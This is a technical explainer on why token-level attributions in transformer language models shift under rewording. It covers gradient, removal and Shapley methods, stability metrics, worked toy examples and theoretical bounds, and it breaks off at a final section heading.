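# Instability of token-level attributions in transformer language models

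## What token attributions are and how their stability is measured

A token attribution scores each piece of a language model's input by how much it contributed to a particular output. If a classifier labels a restaurant review positive, an attribution might give "delicious" a score of 0.4, "slow" a score of −0.2 and "the" a score near zero. Developers use these scores to find out why a model made a mistake, and some companies show them to customers or auditors as the reason for a decision. The scores can change when someone fixes a typo, swaps in a synonym or reorders the clauses, even though the model's output stays the same. Researchers call this instability. How much of it a study finds depends on the model and, to a surprising degree, on the definitions the study uses.

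### From text to a target score

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In Mindful Modeler's blog post on attribution, *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, the question "Is this the Krusty Krab?" becomes eight tokens, with "Krusty" split into "Kr" and "usty". The network then turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that encodes the token and its position. In each of the attention layers that follow, every position takes in a weighted average of information from other positions. The weights depend on the text, so the effect of one word depends on the words around it. An encoder model such as BERT reads the whole text in both directions, and developers usually fine-tune it to classify text. A decoder model such as Llama predicts the next token from the tokens before it.

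Attribution methods explain a single number, the target score. For an encoder, this is usually the probability of the predicted label or its logit, the raw value before the network converts its outputs into probabilities. Mindful Modeler points out that a decoder is also a classifier, with one class for each token in its vocabulary (about 200,000 for GPT-5). The analyst picks one of those classes. For the Krusty Krab question, the most likely next token was "No", with a log-probability of −1.02, or about 36%. An attribution assigns each token in the question a share in raising or lowering that number.

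Answers longer than one token need a further decision. *DeltaTrace* (2026), which presents an attribution method for reasoning models, adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens in the chosen stretch of the answer:

$$F(x;y)=\sum_{t}\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is a token of the answer, and $y_{<t}$ is the generated prefix, the earlier answer tokens that the model takes as input when predicting $y_t$. The answer stays fixed while the prompt changes, because if the model generated a new answer each time, the scores before and after the change would apply to different texts.

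### Gradient methods

Write $s$ for the target score and $e_i$ for the embedding of token $i$. The gradient $\partial s/\partial e_i$ tells how fast the score would rise if each number in the embedding grew a little. That is a vector with hundreds or thousands of entries, and the token needs one score. Yin, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP*, test two common ways of getting there, the gradient norm and gradient times input:

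$$\left\|\frac{\partial s}{\partial e_i}\right\|_2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \left(\frac{\partial s}{\partial e_i}\right)^{\top} e_i$$

The norm is never negative, so it shows that the output is sensitive to a token but not in which direction, whereas the dot product has a sign. There are other reductions, such as the plain mean of the entries, and the choice matters even for a tiny network. In *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2025) ran seven explainers on one seven-word sentence and a single-layer transformer. Four of the explainers differed only in how they reduced the same gradient to one number, and the seven results differed on which words mattered.

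A gradient describes the model only at the exact input, which can mislead where the output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable case: a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, although $x$ made all the difference to the result. Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline input $x'$ to the real input $x$ and multiplies by the distance travelled:

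$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x'+\alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying this by the distance, 2, gives $x$ a score of 1. For text, $x_i$ is one entry of one token's embedding, and a token's score is the sum of its entries' scores.

The scores add up to $F(x)-F(x')$, a property called completeness. It holds when $F$ is smooth enough, but only approximately once a computer replaces the integral with a sum over a few dozen or a few hundred steps. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, measured the gap between the sum of the scores and $F(x)-F(x')$ on OLMoE-1B-7B, a model that routes each token through a few of its many sub-networks. With 200 steps, the median gap was still 47% of the change in $F$, because the routing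 switched between sets of sub-networks along the path. Freezing the routing cut the gap to 17%.

The baseline is supposed to represent an absence of information. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest an all-zero embedding for text. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of course notes on attribution, lists padding tokens, mask tokens, average embeddings and random text as alternatives, and warns that the choice can change the scores dramatically. Decoders have no good baseline. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) explains that training a model to fill in masked tokens teaches it to treat the mask token as missing information, whereas ordinary next-token training does not teach a model to treat a zero embedding or a padding token that way.

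### Removal methods

Analysts who cannot see inside a model can still delete words and watch the output. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) is an early statement of the idea. In its simplest form, the leave-one-out score of word $w_i$ is the fall in the target score when that word goes. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, write it as

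$$\mathrm{Imp}(w_i;x)=P(\hat y\mid x)-P(\hat y\mid x_{-i})$$

where $\hat y$ is the label that the model predicted for the full text and $x_{-i}$ is the text without word $i$. A text of $n$ words takes $n+1$ calls to the model. Some versions replace the word with a neutral token where others delete it.

LIME removes many words at once. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, generate a sample of texts from which random sets of words are missing, run the model $f$ on each, and fit a linear model $g$ with one coefficient per word, which serves as the word's score. The fit minimises

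$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2+\Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\big(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\big)$$

Here $z$ is a copy of the text with some words removed, and $z'$ is a binary vector marking which words remain. The weight $\pi_x$ decreases as the distance $D$ from the original text grows, and the width $\sigma$ sets how quickly it decreases. The term $\Omega$ limits how many words can have nonzero coefficients.

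Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. Let $v(S)$ be the target score when only the words in the set $S$ are present. The Shapley value of word $i$ is its marginal contribution averaged over all orders in which the $n$ words could be added:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) shows that Shapley values are the only additive attribution that satisfies three conditions. The scores must add up to the output, absent features must score zero, and if the model changes so that it depends on a feature at least as much as before, that feature's score must not fall. Calculating Shapley values exactly requires evaluating every subset of the features, which means more than a million subsets for twenty words, so practical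 versions evaluate only a sample. Lundberg and Lee also prove that a LIME-style regression returns exactly the Shapley values if its weights take one particular form.

These attributions depend on what it means for a word to be "absent". Deleting a word can leave an ungrammatical text unlike anything in the training data. Replacing it with a word of the same kind, such as one place name with another, keeps the sentence natural, but the attribution then measures the effect of using one place name rather than the other. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematics, distinguishes two ways to average over replacements. One ignores the remaining words when choosing replacements, while the other uses only replacements that fit them. The two give the same Shapley values only when features are independent, which words in a sentence are not.

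### A three-word review

Suppose a sentiment classifier gives the review "not bad food" and its fragments these probabilities of being positive (the numbers are invented):

| Words present | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| none | 0.50 |
| not | 0.40 |
| bad | 0.10 |
| food | 0.50 |
| not bad | 0.80 |
| not food | 0.30 |
| bad food | 0.10 |
| not bad food | 0.80 |

Each word's leave-one-out score is the value in the last row minus the value in the two-word row that omits that word. Removing "not" leaves "bad food" at 0.10, so "not" scores 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70. Removing "bad" leaves "not food" at 0.30, so "bad" scores 0.50. Removing "food" leaves "not bad" at 0.80, so "food" scores 0.

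For the Shapley values, add the words one at a time in each of the six possible orders and note how far each one moves the probability:

| Order of adding | not | bad | food |
|---|---|---|---|
| not, bad, food | −0.10 | +0.40 | 0.00 |
| not, food, bad | −0.10 | +0.50 | −0.10 |
| bad, not, food | +0.70 | −0.40 | 0.00 |
| bad, food, not | +0.70 | −0.40 | 0.00 |
| food, not, bad | −0.20 | +0.50 | 0.00 |
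| food, bad, not | +0.70 | −0.40 | 0.00 |
| Average | 0.28 | 0.03 | −0.02 |

Before rounding, the Shapley values add up to 0.30, the difference between the probabilities for the full review (0.80) and the empty text (0.50). The leave-one-out scores add up to 1.20, a total with no particular meaning. Both methods rank "not" as the most important word, but they differ on "bad", which scores 0.50 under leave-one-out and 0.03 under Shapley. "Bad" raises the probability when "not" is present and lowers it otherwise. Leave-one-out measures only the effect when "not" is present, while the Shapley value averages over both cases.

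LIME can come close to either score, depending on its width $\sigma$. If it used all eight rows and weighted them equally, "bad" would get 0.025. As $\sigma$ shrinks, the rows with two or three missing words lose their weight, and the coefficient approaches the leave-one-out score of 0.50. The model and the review stay the same throughout, and random sampling plays no part.

Such disagreements do not necessarily mean that one method is wrong. Sundararajan and colleagues compare integrated gradients with Shapley values on the function $\min(x_1,x_2)$, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$ because it is the smaller value throughout the path from baseline to input, while the Shapley calculation gives each variable one half. They write that preferring either result is "somewhat subjective".

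### Four sources of variation

Two attributions that one might expect to match can differ because of the wording of the input, the set-up of the explanation, random sampling, or the trained model.

The wording includes typos, synonyms, word order, full paraphrases and the format of the prompt around the text. The set-up includes all the analyst's choices, which are the method, the baseline, the meaning of "absent", the width of LIME's weighting and the target score. Small decisions here have large effects. On 120 short questions, Nguyen used integrated gradients to explain the same output tokens with three target scores: their logit, log-probability and probability. The resulting rankings of the prompt tokens had correlations of only 0.47 to 0.62, where 1 would mean the same order. The correlation was lowest between the rankings for probability and log-probability, although these two scores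 always rise and fall together. Integrated gradients averages along a path, and the two scores weight parts of that path differently. Leave-one-out would have given the same ranking from highest to lowest for both scores. In a broader comparison by Krishna and colleagues, cited by Sarpong and Commey, six methods were applied to the same predictions on four tasks, and the median rank correlation between them was below 0.5.

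LIME draws its thinned-out texts at random, and approximate Shapley values use a random selection of orders or subsets, so two runs with different random seeds give different scores for the same text and model. The trained model also varies when developers repeat the training from another seed, which gives it different weights and perhaps the same accuracy. Yin and colleagues average their results over three training runs.

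Instability here covers changes in an explanation that come from wording, set-up or sampling. It excludes retraining, which produces a different model whose explanation may well be right to differ. Separating the three sources takes some care, because a researcher who rewords a text and then reruns LIME has changed both the wording and the random sample. Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025) met this problem in *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*. Under one very strict similarity measure, nearly every reworded text appeared to have a new explanation, and they put most of that down to LIME's own sampling.

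### Measures of stability

An attribution method is stable if its scores stay the same under a change that should not matter, and faithful to the extent that they reflect what the model's output depends on. A method that always gave its highest score to the first word of a text would be stable under most edits but unfaithful, or "stably misleading" in the words of Zhang and colleagues.

The bluntest measure is the flip rate, the share of cases in which the highest-scoring word changes after an edit. For $N$ texts $x_i$ with edited versions $\tilde x_i$,

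$$\mathrm{FR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\mathrm{top}_1(x_i)\neq \mathrm{top}_1(\tilde x_i)\big]$$

Zhang and colleagues break ties by taking the leftmost word. They compute the rate only over cases where the edit did not change the predicted label, since an explanation should change when the decision does.

Top-k overlap compares the sets of the $k$ highest-scoring tokens from two attributions. Many papers report it as a Jaccard index, the number of shared tokens divided by the number of distinct tokens across both sets. If the two sets share four of their five tokens, the Jaccard index is 4/6, or 0.67, whereas the plain share of tokens in common is 4/5, or 0.80.

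Rank correlation uses the whole ordering. Spearman's version, for $n$ tokens whose ranks differ by $d_i$ and no ties, is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Rank correlation runs from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for an identical one. Yin and colleagues use it to test stability by searching for the synonym replacements that change the ranking most, with a limit on the number of words replaced and a small tolerance for changes in the model's score. They report the correlation for that worst case. A flip rate over random typos is an average over edits, so it cannot be compared with this worst-case correlation, even for the same model.

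The local Lipschitz ratio is also a worst-case measure, and it takes the size of the edit into account. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, divide the change in the explanation by the change in the input and take the largest value among nearby inputs:

$$L(x)=\max_{x'\,:\,\|x-x'\|\le\epsilon}\frac{\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|_2}{\|x-x'\|_2}$$

where $\phi(x)$ is the list of scores for $x$. (The 2018 paper prints "argmax" in this formula; *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) has the intended maximum.) For inputs that cannot vary continuously, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola restrict the search to examples that exist in a dataset. They name no value that counts as good and use the ratio only to compare methods. Text adds two difficulties. Someone has to decide what the distance between two sentences is, and multiplying all the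 scores by ten multiplies the ratio by ten, so methods with different units need rescaling before anyone compares them.

An invented example shows how far these measures can diverge. Take the gradient norms for "The plot drags but actors shine" and for two edits that keep all six words:

| Word | Original | Edit A | Edit B |
|---|---|---|---|
| shine | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| drags | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
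| but | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| actors | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| plot | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| the | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.12 |

| Measure, against the original | Edit A | Edit B |
|---|---|---|
| Top word changed | yes | no |
| Top-3 overlap (Jaccard) | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.94 | −0.14 |
| Distance between score lists | 0.014 | 0.28 |

Edit A counts as a flip because two nearly equal scores swapped order by a margin of a hundredth. Edit B does not, although "drags" fell from second place to last. If both edits are equally large, the explanation changes about twenty times as much per unit of input change under B. *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023) attributes such differences to what each measure ignores. The Jaccard index ignores order and the size of the scores, and a plain distance between scores ignores order. The paper favours rank-biased overlap, which compares the top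 one, the top two, the top three and so on, and gives the early comparisons more weight.

### Matching tokens between a text and its paraphrase

All of these measures require matching tokens in the edited text to tokens in the original. Even a typo makes this difficult, because the misspelt word breaks into unfamiliar fragments. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) compared character edits and word edits at the same noise level. Word edits changed about a tenth of the token sequence, while character edits changed between 66% and 86%, and the ratio ranged from 6 to 10 across five tokenizers. Less noticeable edits can also change the tokens while a reader sees the same word. *perturber* (2026), a tool for altering text while keeping its meaning, includes several such edits, such as changing capitals, removing an apostrophe, or inserting an invisible character inside a word.

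The usual solution is to compare words instead of tokens, giving each word the sum of its tokens' scores. This works for integrated gradients and Shapley values, whose scores are designed to be summed. It is harder to justify for gradient norms, because a word may score higher merely because it is split into more tokens.

Zhang and colleagues define the top word by its position in the text and give no rule for matching positions after words are deleted or shuffled. Read literally, their formula counts a flip whenever a word before the top word is deleted, even if the top word stays the same, because its position number drops by one. It counts no flip when a synonym replaces the top word and ranks top itself. Comparing the words themselves would give the opposite result in both cases. Back-translation, in which software translates a sentence into another language and back, may leave no one-to-one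 match between the original words and the new ones.

Burger and colleagues changed "a lot" to "a lots" and "vomit" to "puked" in a patient's description of symptoms, and LIME's top six words went from heartburn, eat, vomit, choking, feel, lot to heartburn, choking, puked, eat, like, pain. Three words appear in both lists, which gives a Jaccard index of 3/9, or 0.33. Counting "puked" and "vomit" as the same item raises the index to 4/8, or 0.50. For the complete lists, they report similarities from 0.10 to 0.90 depending on the measure. They call the measure that gives the lowest figure Kendall's tau, which is a standard rank correlation based on swapped pairs, but their printed formula is far stricter because it counts the positions at which the two lists hold different words.

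Burger and colleagues then repeated an experiment with a softer matching rule. They had searched for rewordings that pushed the similarity of LIME explanations below a threshold, using a small encoder that assigns diagnoses to symptom descriptions averaging 29 words. The new rule paired each replaced word with its replacement and gave partial credit based on how close the two were in a table of word embeddings. At a threshold of 50%, the share of successful searches fell from 98% to 8% under the Jaccard index and from 92% to zero under a measure based on differences in rank. It was still 24% under the version of rank-biased overlap that puts most weight on the top words. Much of the instability under the strict rule therefore came from counting synonyms as different words. But the soft rule has its own bias. Burger and colleagues note that embeddings will probably give even "good" and "frog"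 some similarity, so part of the drop may come from credit for pairs that no reader would call synonyms.

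## Why a small rewording can move the scores

Counting synonyms as matches removes some of the instability, but not the part caused by how each method divides credit between words. A rule involving only two words is enough to show this remaining instability.

### Words that duplicate each other

Suppose a classifier outputs 1, for a negative review, if the text contains "dull" or "tedious", and 0 if it contains neither. Write $a=1$ when "dull" is present and $b=1$ when "tedious" is present. The rule is then

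$$f(a,b)=1-(1-a)(1-b)$$

For "The film is dull", every method gives "dull" a score of 1. Removing the word lowers the output from 1 to 0. The gradient with respect to $a$ is $1-b$, which equals 1 because "tedious" is absent, and it stays at 1 along the whole integrated gradients path. No other word affects the output, so the Shapley value is also 1.

Now the writer changes the sentence to "The film is dull and tedious". The output is still 1, but both leave-one-out scores are 0, because either word alone keeps the output at 1. Gradient times input also gives both words 0, since the gradients $1-b$ and $1-a$ are both 0. The Shapley value of each word is 1/2, because the word added first raises the output from 0 to 1, the second adds nothing, and each word comes first in half of the orders. Integrated gradients also gives each word 1/2. It raises $a$ and $b$ together from 0 to 1, and when both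 equal $\alpha$, the gradient for each word is $1-\alpha$, which averages 1/2 over the path.

With $n$ synonyms, each one's Shapley and integrated-gradients scores fall to $1/n$, which can change which word ranks first. Suppose "overpriced" adds a further 0.6 to the target score regardless of the review's other words. In "dull and overpriced", the Shapley values are 1 for "dull" and 0.6 for "overpriced". In "dull, tedious and overpriced", they are 0.5 each for "dull" and "tedious" and 0.6 for "overpriced", so "overpriced" now ranks first even though the target score is still 1.6.

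All of these scores are correct. In the short sentence the output depends on "dull", but in the longer one it would stay the same if either adjective alone were removed. A model can give two texts the same output even when that output depends on their words in different ways, and a faithful attribution then has to differ between them.

### Words that work only together

Someone might also rewrite "bad" as "not good". Suppose the classifier outputs 1 for "bad" and for "not" and "good" together, but 0 for "not" or "good" alone. If $a$ and $b$ now mark the presence of "not" and "good", the rule for the pair is $f(a,b)=ab$. Removing either word lowers the output to 0, so both leave-one-out scores are 1. The gradients are $b$ and $a$, which both equal 1. The Shapley calculation credits whichever word is added last, so each word gets 1/2. Integrated gradients averages $\alpha$ over the path, which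 also gives 1/2.

| Method | "dull" or "bad" alone | "dull" and "tedious", each | "not" and "good", each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Gradient times input | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| LIME | 1 | 0 to 1/2 | 1/2 to 1 |
| Shapley value | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

LIME again ranges with its width, from the leave-one-out score to, in this two-word case, the Shapley value.

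The three phrasings produce the same output, but their leave-one-out scores add up to 1, 0 and 2. Shapley and integrated-gradients scores add up to 1 for all three, so an analyst can compare paraphrases more easily by adding up the scores within a phrase. Adding up leave-one-out scores does not help, but deleting the whole phrase at once does, because deleting "not good" lowers the output by 1, as deleting "bad" does.

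### Embeddings, attention and curvature

A real model receives embeddings, and two words that a reader would treat as interchangeable can have embeddings that are far apart. How much this affects the scores depends on the method. If "tedious" replaces "dull" and nothing else changes, deleting that word leaves the same text in both versions, so its leave-one-out score changes by exactly as much as the target score does. If the probability of "negative" stays at 0.93, the replaced word's leave-one-out score also stays the same. Gradient scores can change even then, because both the embedding and the gradient at that embedding are new. Integrated gradients scores still sum to $F(x)-F(x')$, but the method follows a new path to a new endpoint and may divide the total differently.

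The scores of the other words can move under any method. Lopardo and colleagues derive the gradient for token $t$ in a model with one attention layer and a linear output:

$$\nabla_{e_t} f=\alpha_t W_v^{\top}W_\ell^{\top}+\frac{\alpha_t}{\sqrt{d}}\,W_\ell\Big(v_t-\sum_s\alpha_s v_s\Big)W_k^{\top}q$$

Here $\alpha_t$ is the token's attention weight, $v_t$ is the vector that the token contributes to the average, $q$ is the query vector that sets the attention weights, $d$ is the length of $q$, and the matrices $W$ hold trained parameters. The attention weights depend on the rest of the text because they add up to 1, so a word gains weight only if others lose it. The sum in the brackets also depends on the rest of the text because it is an average over all tokens.

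Suppose "dull" has a raw attention weight of 4 and four other words have 1 each. Its share of the total is 4/8, or 0.50. If a synonym with a raw weight of 4 replaces one of the other words, that share drops to 4/11, or 0.36, even though "dull" itself hasn't changed. LIME scores depend on the same weights. Lopardo and colleagues prove that, for long texts and a wide weighting, a word's LIME coefficient is approximately proportional to its contribution to the average minus the contribution an "unknown word" token would make in its place.

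Curvature adds to the problem for plain gradients. For example, the function $f(x)=x+0.01\sin(100x)$ is a straight line with a ripple too small to notice on a graph. Its slope is $1+\cos(100x)$, which is about 2 at $x=1.005$ and about 0 at $x=1.037$. Between these points, the output rises only from 1.005 to 1.037. A removal score that compares $f(x)$ with $f(0)$ also rises by about 3%, while a gradient score falls to about 0.

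*On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) shows that removal scores are guaranteed to change slowly if the model's output does, whereas the same guarantee for gradient scores requires the gradient to change slowly too. A trained network may satisfy the first condition but be far from satisfying the second.

### Removed words and split words

Deleting a word damages some wordings more than others. Deleting "not" from "I could not finish it" leaves a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning. If the sentence is reworded as "I gave up on it", deleting "up" leaves "I gave on it", so the score measures how the model responds to broken English.

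Training does little to determine how a model responds to the fragments left when tokens are removed. Lin and colleagues prove a bound for two models whose outputs always lie between $-B$ and $B$. Even if the models agree on every realistic input, their predictions with features removed can differ by as much as $2B$, the full range, when the removal produces only unrealistic inputs. A removal score may therefore depend on behaviour that the training data did not determine, and each paraphrase leads to different fragments. The bound compares two models on one input, so it does not measure instability under paraphrase.

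Replacements that fit the remaining words avoid such fragments, but they change with the wording. If "bank" is changed to "lender" in a sentence about a loan, the likely replacements for every other word may change too. Lin and colleagues' bounds show that replacements that fit the context make attributions more robust to changes in the model but less robust to changes in the input.

Tokenization can move scores even when the model treats the old and new spellings alike. In the game that defines Shapley values, each token is a player. Suppose a typo in "tedious" splits it into two tokens, and the model recognises the word only when both are present. With $b_1$ and $b_2$ for the two fragments, the rule becomes

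$$f(a,b_1,b_2)=1-(1-a)(1-b_1b_2)$$

"Dull" now raises the output in four of the six possible orders, all except the two in which it comes last, so its Shapley value is 2/3. Each fragment of "tedious" gets 1/6, for a total of 1/3. Before the typo, each word had 1/2. Integrated gradients gives the same numbers. If the model could recognise the word from either fragment alone, all three tokens would get 1/3, and "tedious" would have the larger total, 2/3.

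Adding up a word's token scores is therefore valid, but the sum is not the score the word would have had as a single player. For Shapley values, the analyst can avoid this problem by treating each word as one player from the start and keeping or removing all its tokens together.

### Bounds on how far the scores can move

Lin and colleagues also prove a limit on instability for removal methods. They call a model $L$-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than $L$ times the distance between two inputs. For inputs $x$ and $x'$ with $d$ features, the attributions then satisfy

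$$\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|_2\;\le\; g\cdot 2\sqrt{d}\cdot\|x-x'\|_2$$

for leave-one-out, Shapley values and Banzhaf values (a relative of the Shapley value that gives every subset of the other features equal weight). The factor $g$ equals $L$ if the method fills gaps with a fixed baseline, or with values drawn without regard to the remaining features. If the replacements fit the remaining features, $g$ is $L+2BM$, where $M$ limits how fast the distribution of suitable replacements can change. Some data distributions have no finite $M$, and then the theorem gives no guarantee.

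The proof has two steps. Replacing the same parts of $x$ and $x'$ with a fixed baseline never moves the two inputs further apart, so each of the $2^d$ predictions on partial inputs changes by at most $L\|x-x'\|$. Every score is a weighted sum of those predictions, whose positive weights add up to 1 and negative weights to −1. Each score therefore changes by at most twice the largest change in a prediction, and combining the $d$ scores into one distance multiplies the bound by $\sqrt{d}$.

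In the "dull or tedious" example, with $a$ and $b$ between 0 and 1, the steepest slope is $\sqrt2$. Adding "tedious" moves the input by 1, and $d=2$, so the bound is $\sqrt2\times2\sqrt2\times1=4$. The leave-one-out scores actually move by 1, from (1, 0) to (0, 0), and the Shapley values by 0.71. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are often far too cautious because they rely on the steepest slope anywhere.

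The bound also gives leave-one-out and Shapley values the same factor, although they behave differently in the example. A second measure, based on the total squared change across all the partial predictions, distinguishes them. By that measure, the Banzhaf value is the most robust of the methods that treat features symmetrically, and leave-one-out is the least robust. The Banzhaf value gains this robustness by giving up the guarantee that scores add up to the output.

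Several assumptions fit text poorly. Both inputs must have the same number of features, but paraphrases often add or drop words. The distance on the right-hand side may be large for synonyms. Limiting the size of the change also does little to preserve the ranking, because nearly equal scores can swap places after a tiny change. Lin and colleagues tested their results on wine-quality data and images but ran no experiments on language. In their tests, penalizing large weights during training made Shapley values more stable.

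Lin and colleagues write that most architectures have a finite $L$ because they are stacks of Lipschitz layers. But in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) prove that standard attention has no finite $L$ if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. In their simplest case, each token is a single number. A token at zero pays equal attention to all tokens, so its output is their mean. Moving it away from zero shifts its attention towards one end of the range, and the output changes faster the further apart the other tokens are. With the trained parameters set to 1 and the other two tokens at −1 and 1, the output changes at a rate of 1. With those two tokens at −10 and 10, the rate is 67.

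Real transformers rescale the vectors before each attention layer, which keeps them within a fixed range and makes the Lipschitz constant finite again. In *How Smooth Is Attention?*, Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023) prove that the constant for one layer then grows no faster than the square root of the number of tokens. On ordinary text in BERT and GPT-2, they measured growth closer to the fourth root. Going from 16 tokens to 256 multiplies the proven bound by 4, while the measured rate would multiply the constant by about 2.

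These figures are for one attention layer. The usual bound for a whole network is the product of its layers' constants, which is more than 500,000 for twelve layers with a constant of 3 each. Removal scores with a fixed baseline therefore have a guarantee, but for a full-size language model it is too weak to rule out any particular change in an attribution.

### Why additive scores fit transformers badly

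Many attribution methods explicitly or implicitly treat the output as a sum, so removing a word with a score of 0.3 should lower the output by 0.3. *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski et al., 2024) proves that transformers cannot compute such sums, except in trivial cases where the output is constant or depends only on the first token.

Leemann and colleagues base their argument on repeated words. In an additive model that gives "dull" a weight of 0.3, the texts "dull", "dull dull" and "dull dull dull" add 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 to the score. Attention takes a weighted average, and the average of identical vectors is the same vector however many copies there are, so the transformer's output is the same for all three texts. They extend the proof from one layer to any number of layers. This redundancy comes from the architecture and needs no learned rule about synonyms.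 Removing one copy from "dull dull dull" leaves the output unchanged, so each copy has a leave-one-out score of exactly 0.

The proof assumes a transformer without positional embeddings, the part of the input that encodes where each token stands. With them, copies of a word are no longer identical, and a network could in principle count them. Leemann and colleagues argue that a network of reasonable size could not learn to undo the averaging for all possible texts, and they support this with an experiment. They generated texts averaging 15 words from a vocabulary of ten, with labels based on a sum of word weights, and trained BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 models on them with positional embeddings left in. When they gave the models the word "perfect" repeated different numbers of times, the outputs were almost constant. Adding layers made no difference, although simple networks without attention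 learned the sum well.

As a remedy they propose SLALOM, which gives each token two numbers, a value $v$ and an importance $s$. The predicted output is an average of the values, weighted by importance:

$$F=\sum_i\alpha_i v_i,\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

SLALOM can handle the redundancy example. If "dull" and "tedious" both have a value of 1, it predicts 1 for either word alone and for the pair, so neither value has to change when the other word appears. But it cannot handle "not good", where each word alone produces 0 and the pair produces 1, because both values would have to be 0 and an average of zeros is 0. An actual transformer does not have this limitation because it applies nonlinear steps after the averaging.

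The mismatch matters more for some uses than for others. Leemann and colleagues report that when they removed up to ten tokens, SLALOM predicted the outputs with as much as 70% less error than its closest competitor. But when they used the scores only to decide which words to delete first from film reviews, ordinary Shapley-based scores did as well as the best version of SLALOM. One number per word can still give a useful ranking for a single text, even though it is a poor basis for predicting what happens when the text changes. They did not test whether SLALOM scores stay the same under paraphrase.

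### Scoring only what the rest of the context lacks

Another response to redundancy is to give no credit for repetition. Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, propose a method called RISE for long prompts, in which instructions and retrieved passages often overlap. It scores whole blocks of the prompt, such as an instruction or a passage, and not single tokens. The score of block $C_i$ is

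$$\mathrm{RISE}(C_i)=\frac{I(C_i;\hat T\mid C_{\setminus i})}{\sum_j I(C_j;\hat T\mid C_{\setminus j})+\varepsilon}$$

where $\hat T$ is the model's output, $C_{\setminus i}$ is the rest of the prompt, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The quantity $I$ is conditional mutual information. It measures how much better someone could predict the output after learning the content of the block, if they already knew everything else. It is an average over many prompts, so a RISE score describes a population of prompts as much as the one in front of the analyst.

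Sengupta and colleagues state two similar-sounding properties that cannot both be true, as the two-word classifier shows. Under their Corollary 1, exact duplicates get a score of zero, but under their Proposition 1, adding a redundant block leaves the scores of all the original blocks unchanged.

In a population of reviews where each word is treated as a block, half the reviews contain "dull" and none contain "tedious". Knowing whether "dull" is present determines the output, which is worth one bit of information, and "dull" has a RISE score of 1. Adding "tedious" to exactly the reviews that contain "dull" changes no outputs, but both words now score 0, as Corollary 1 requires, because each is redundant given the other. Proposition 1 instead implies that "dull" keeps its score of 1, because the added word is redundant.

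A redundant block added to a prompt scores zero by definition. Adding it can still change the old blocks' scores, because those scores now depend on what each old block adds to a prompt that includes the new one.

The scores of blocks unrelated to the duplicate can also change. Suppose the output also has a separate part that indicates whether the review contains "overpriced", which half of the reviews do, independently of "dull". At first the two words each contribute one bit and score 1/2. RISE was meant to withstand the addition of a duplicate, but adding "tedious" changes the scores to 0 for "dull", 0 for "tedious" and 1 for "overpriced".

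Sengupta and colleagues give the example of a person who asks the way to a café and gets the same directions from two people, one after the other. They want the first adviser to get the credit and the second almost none. Their formula doesn't take into account who spoke first, so it gives both zero.

The experiments do not support the claim of stability. On 20 question-answering prompts with added duplicates and paraphrases, the rank correlation between attributions was 0.31 for RISE, 0.68 for attention weights and 0.81 for a method that removes blocks. Sengupta and colleagues regard the low correlation as intended, because RISE moves credit away from repeated material. But RISE also split credit between duplicates more than attention weights did, scoring 0.50 against 0.29 on a measure where lower is better. Their appendix reports much better results for RISE, with correlations from 0.69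 to 0.74 and splits of at most 0.10, and they do not explain the difference. In a further test on GPT-2, RISE and leave-one-out had identical means and standard deviations on both measures, which suggests that the two methods were doing the same calculation in that test.

### What the Attribution Impossibility proves

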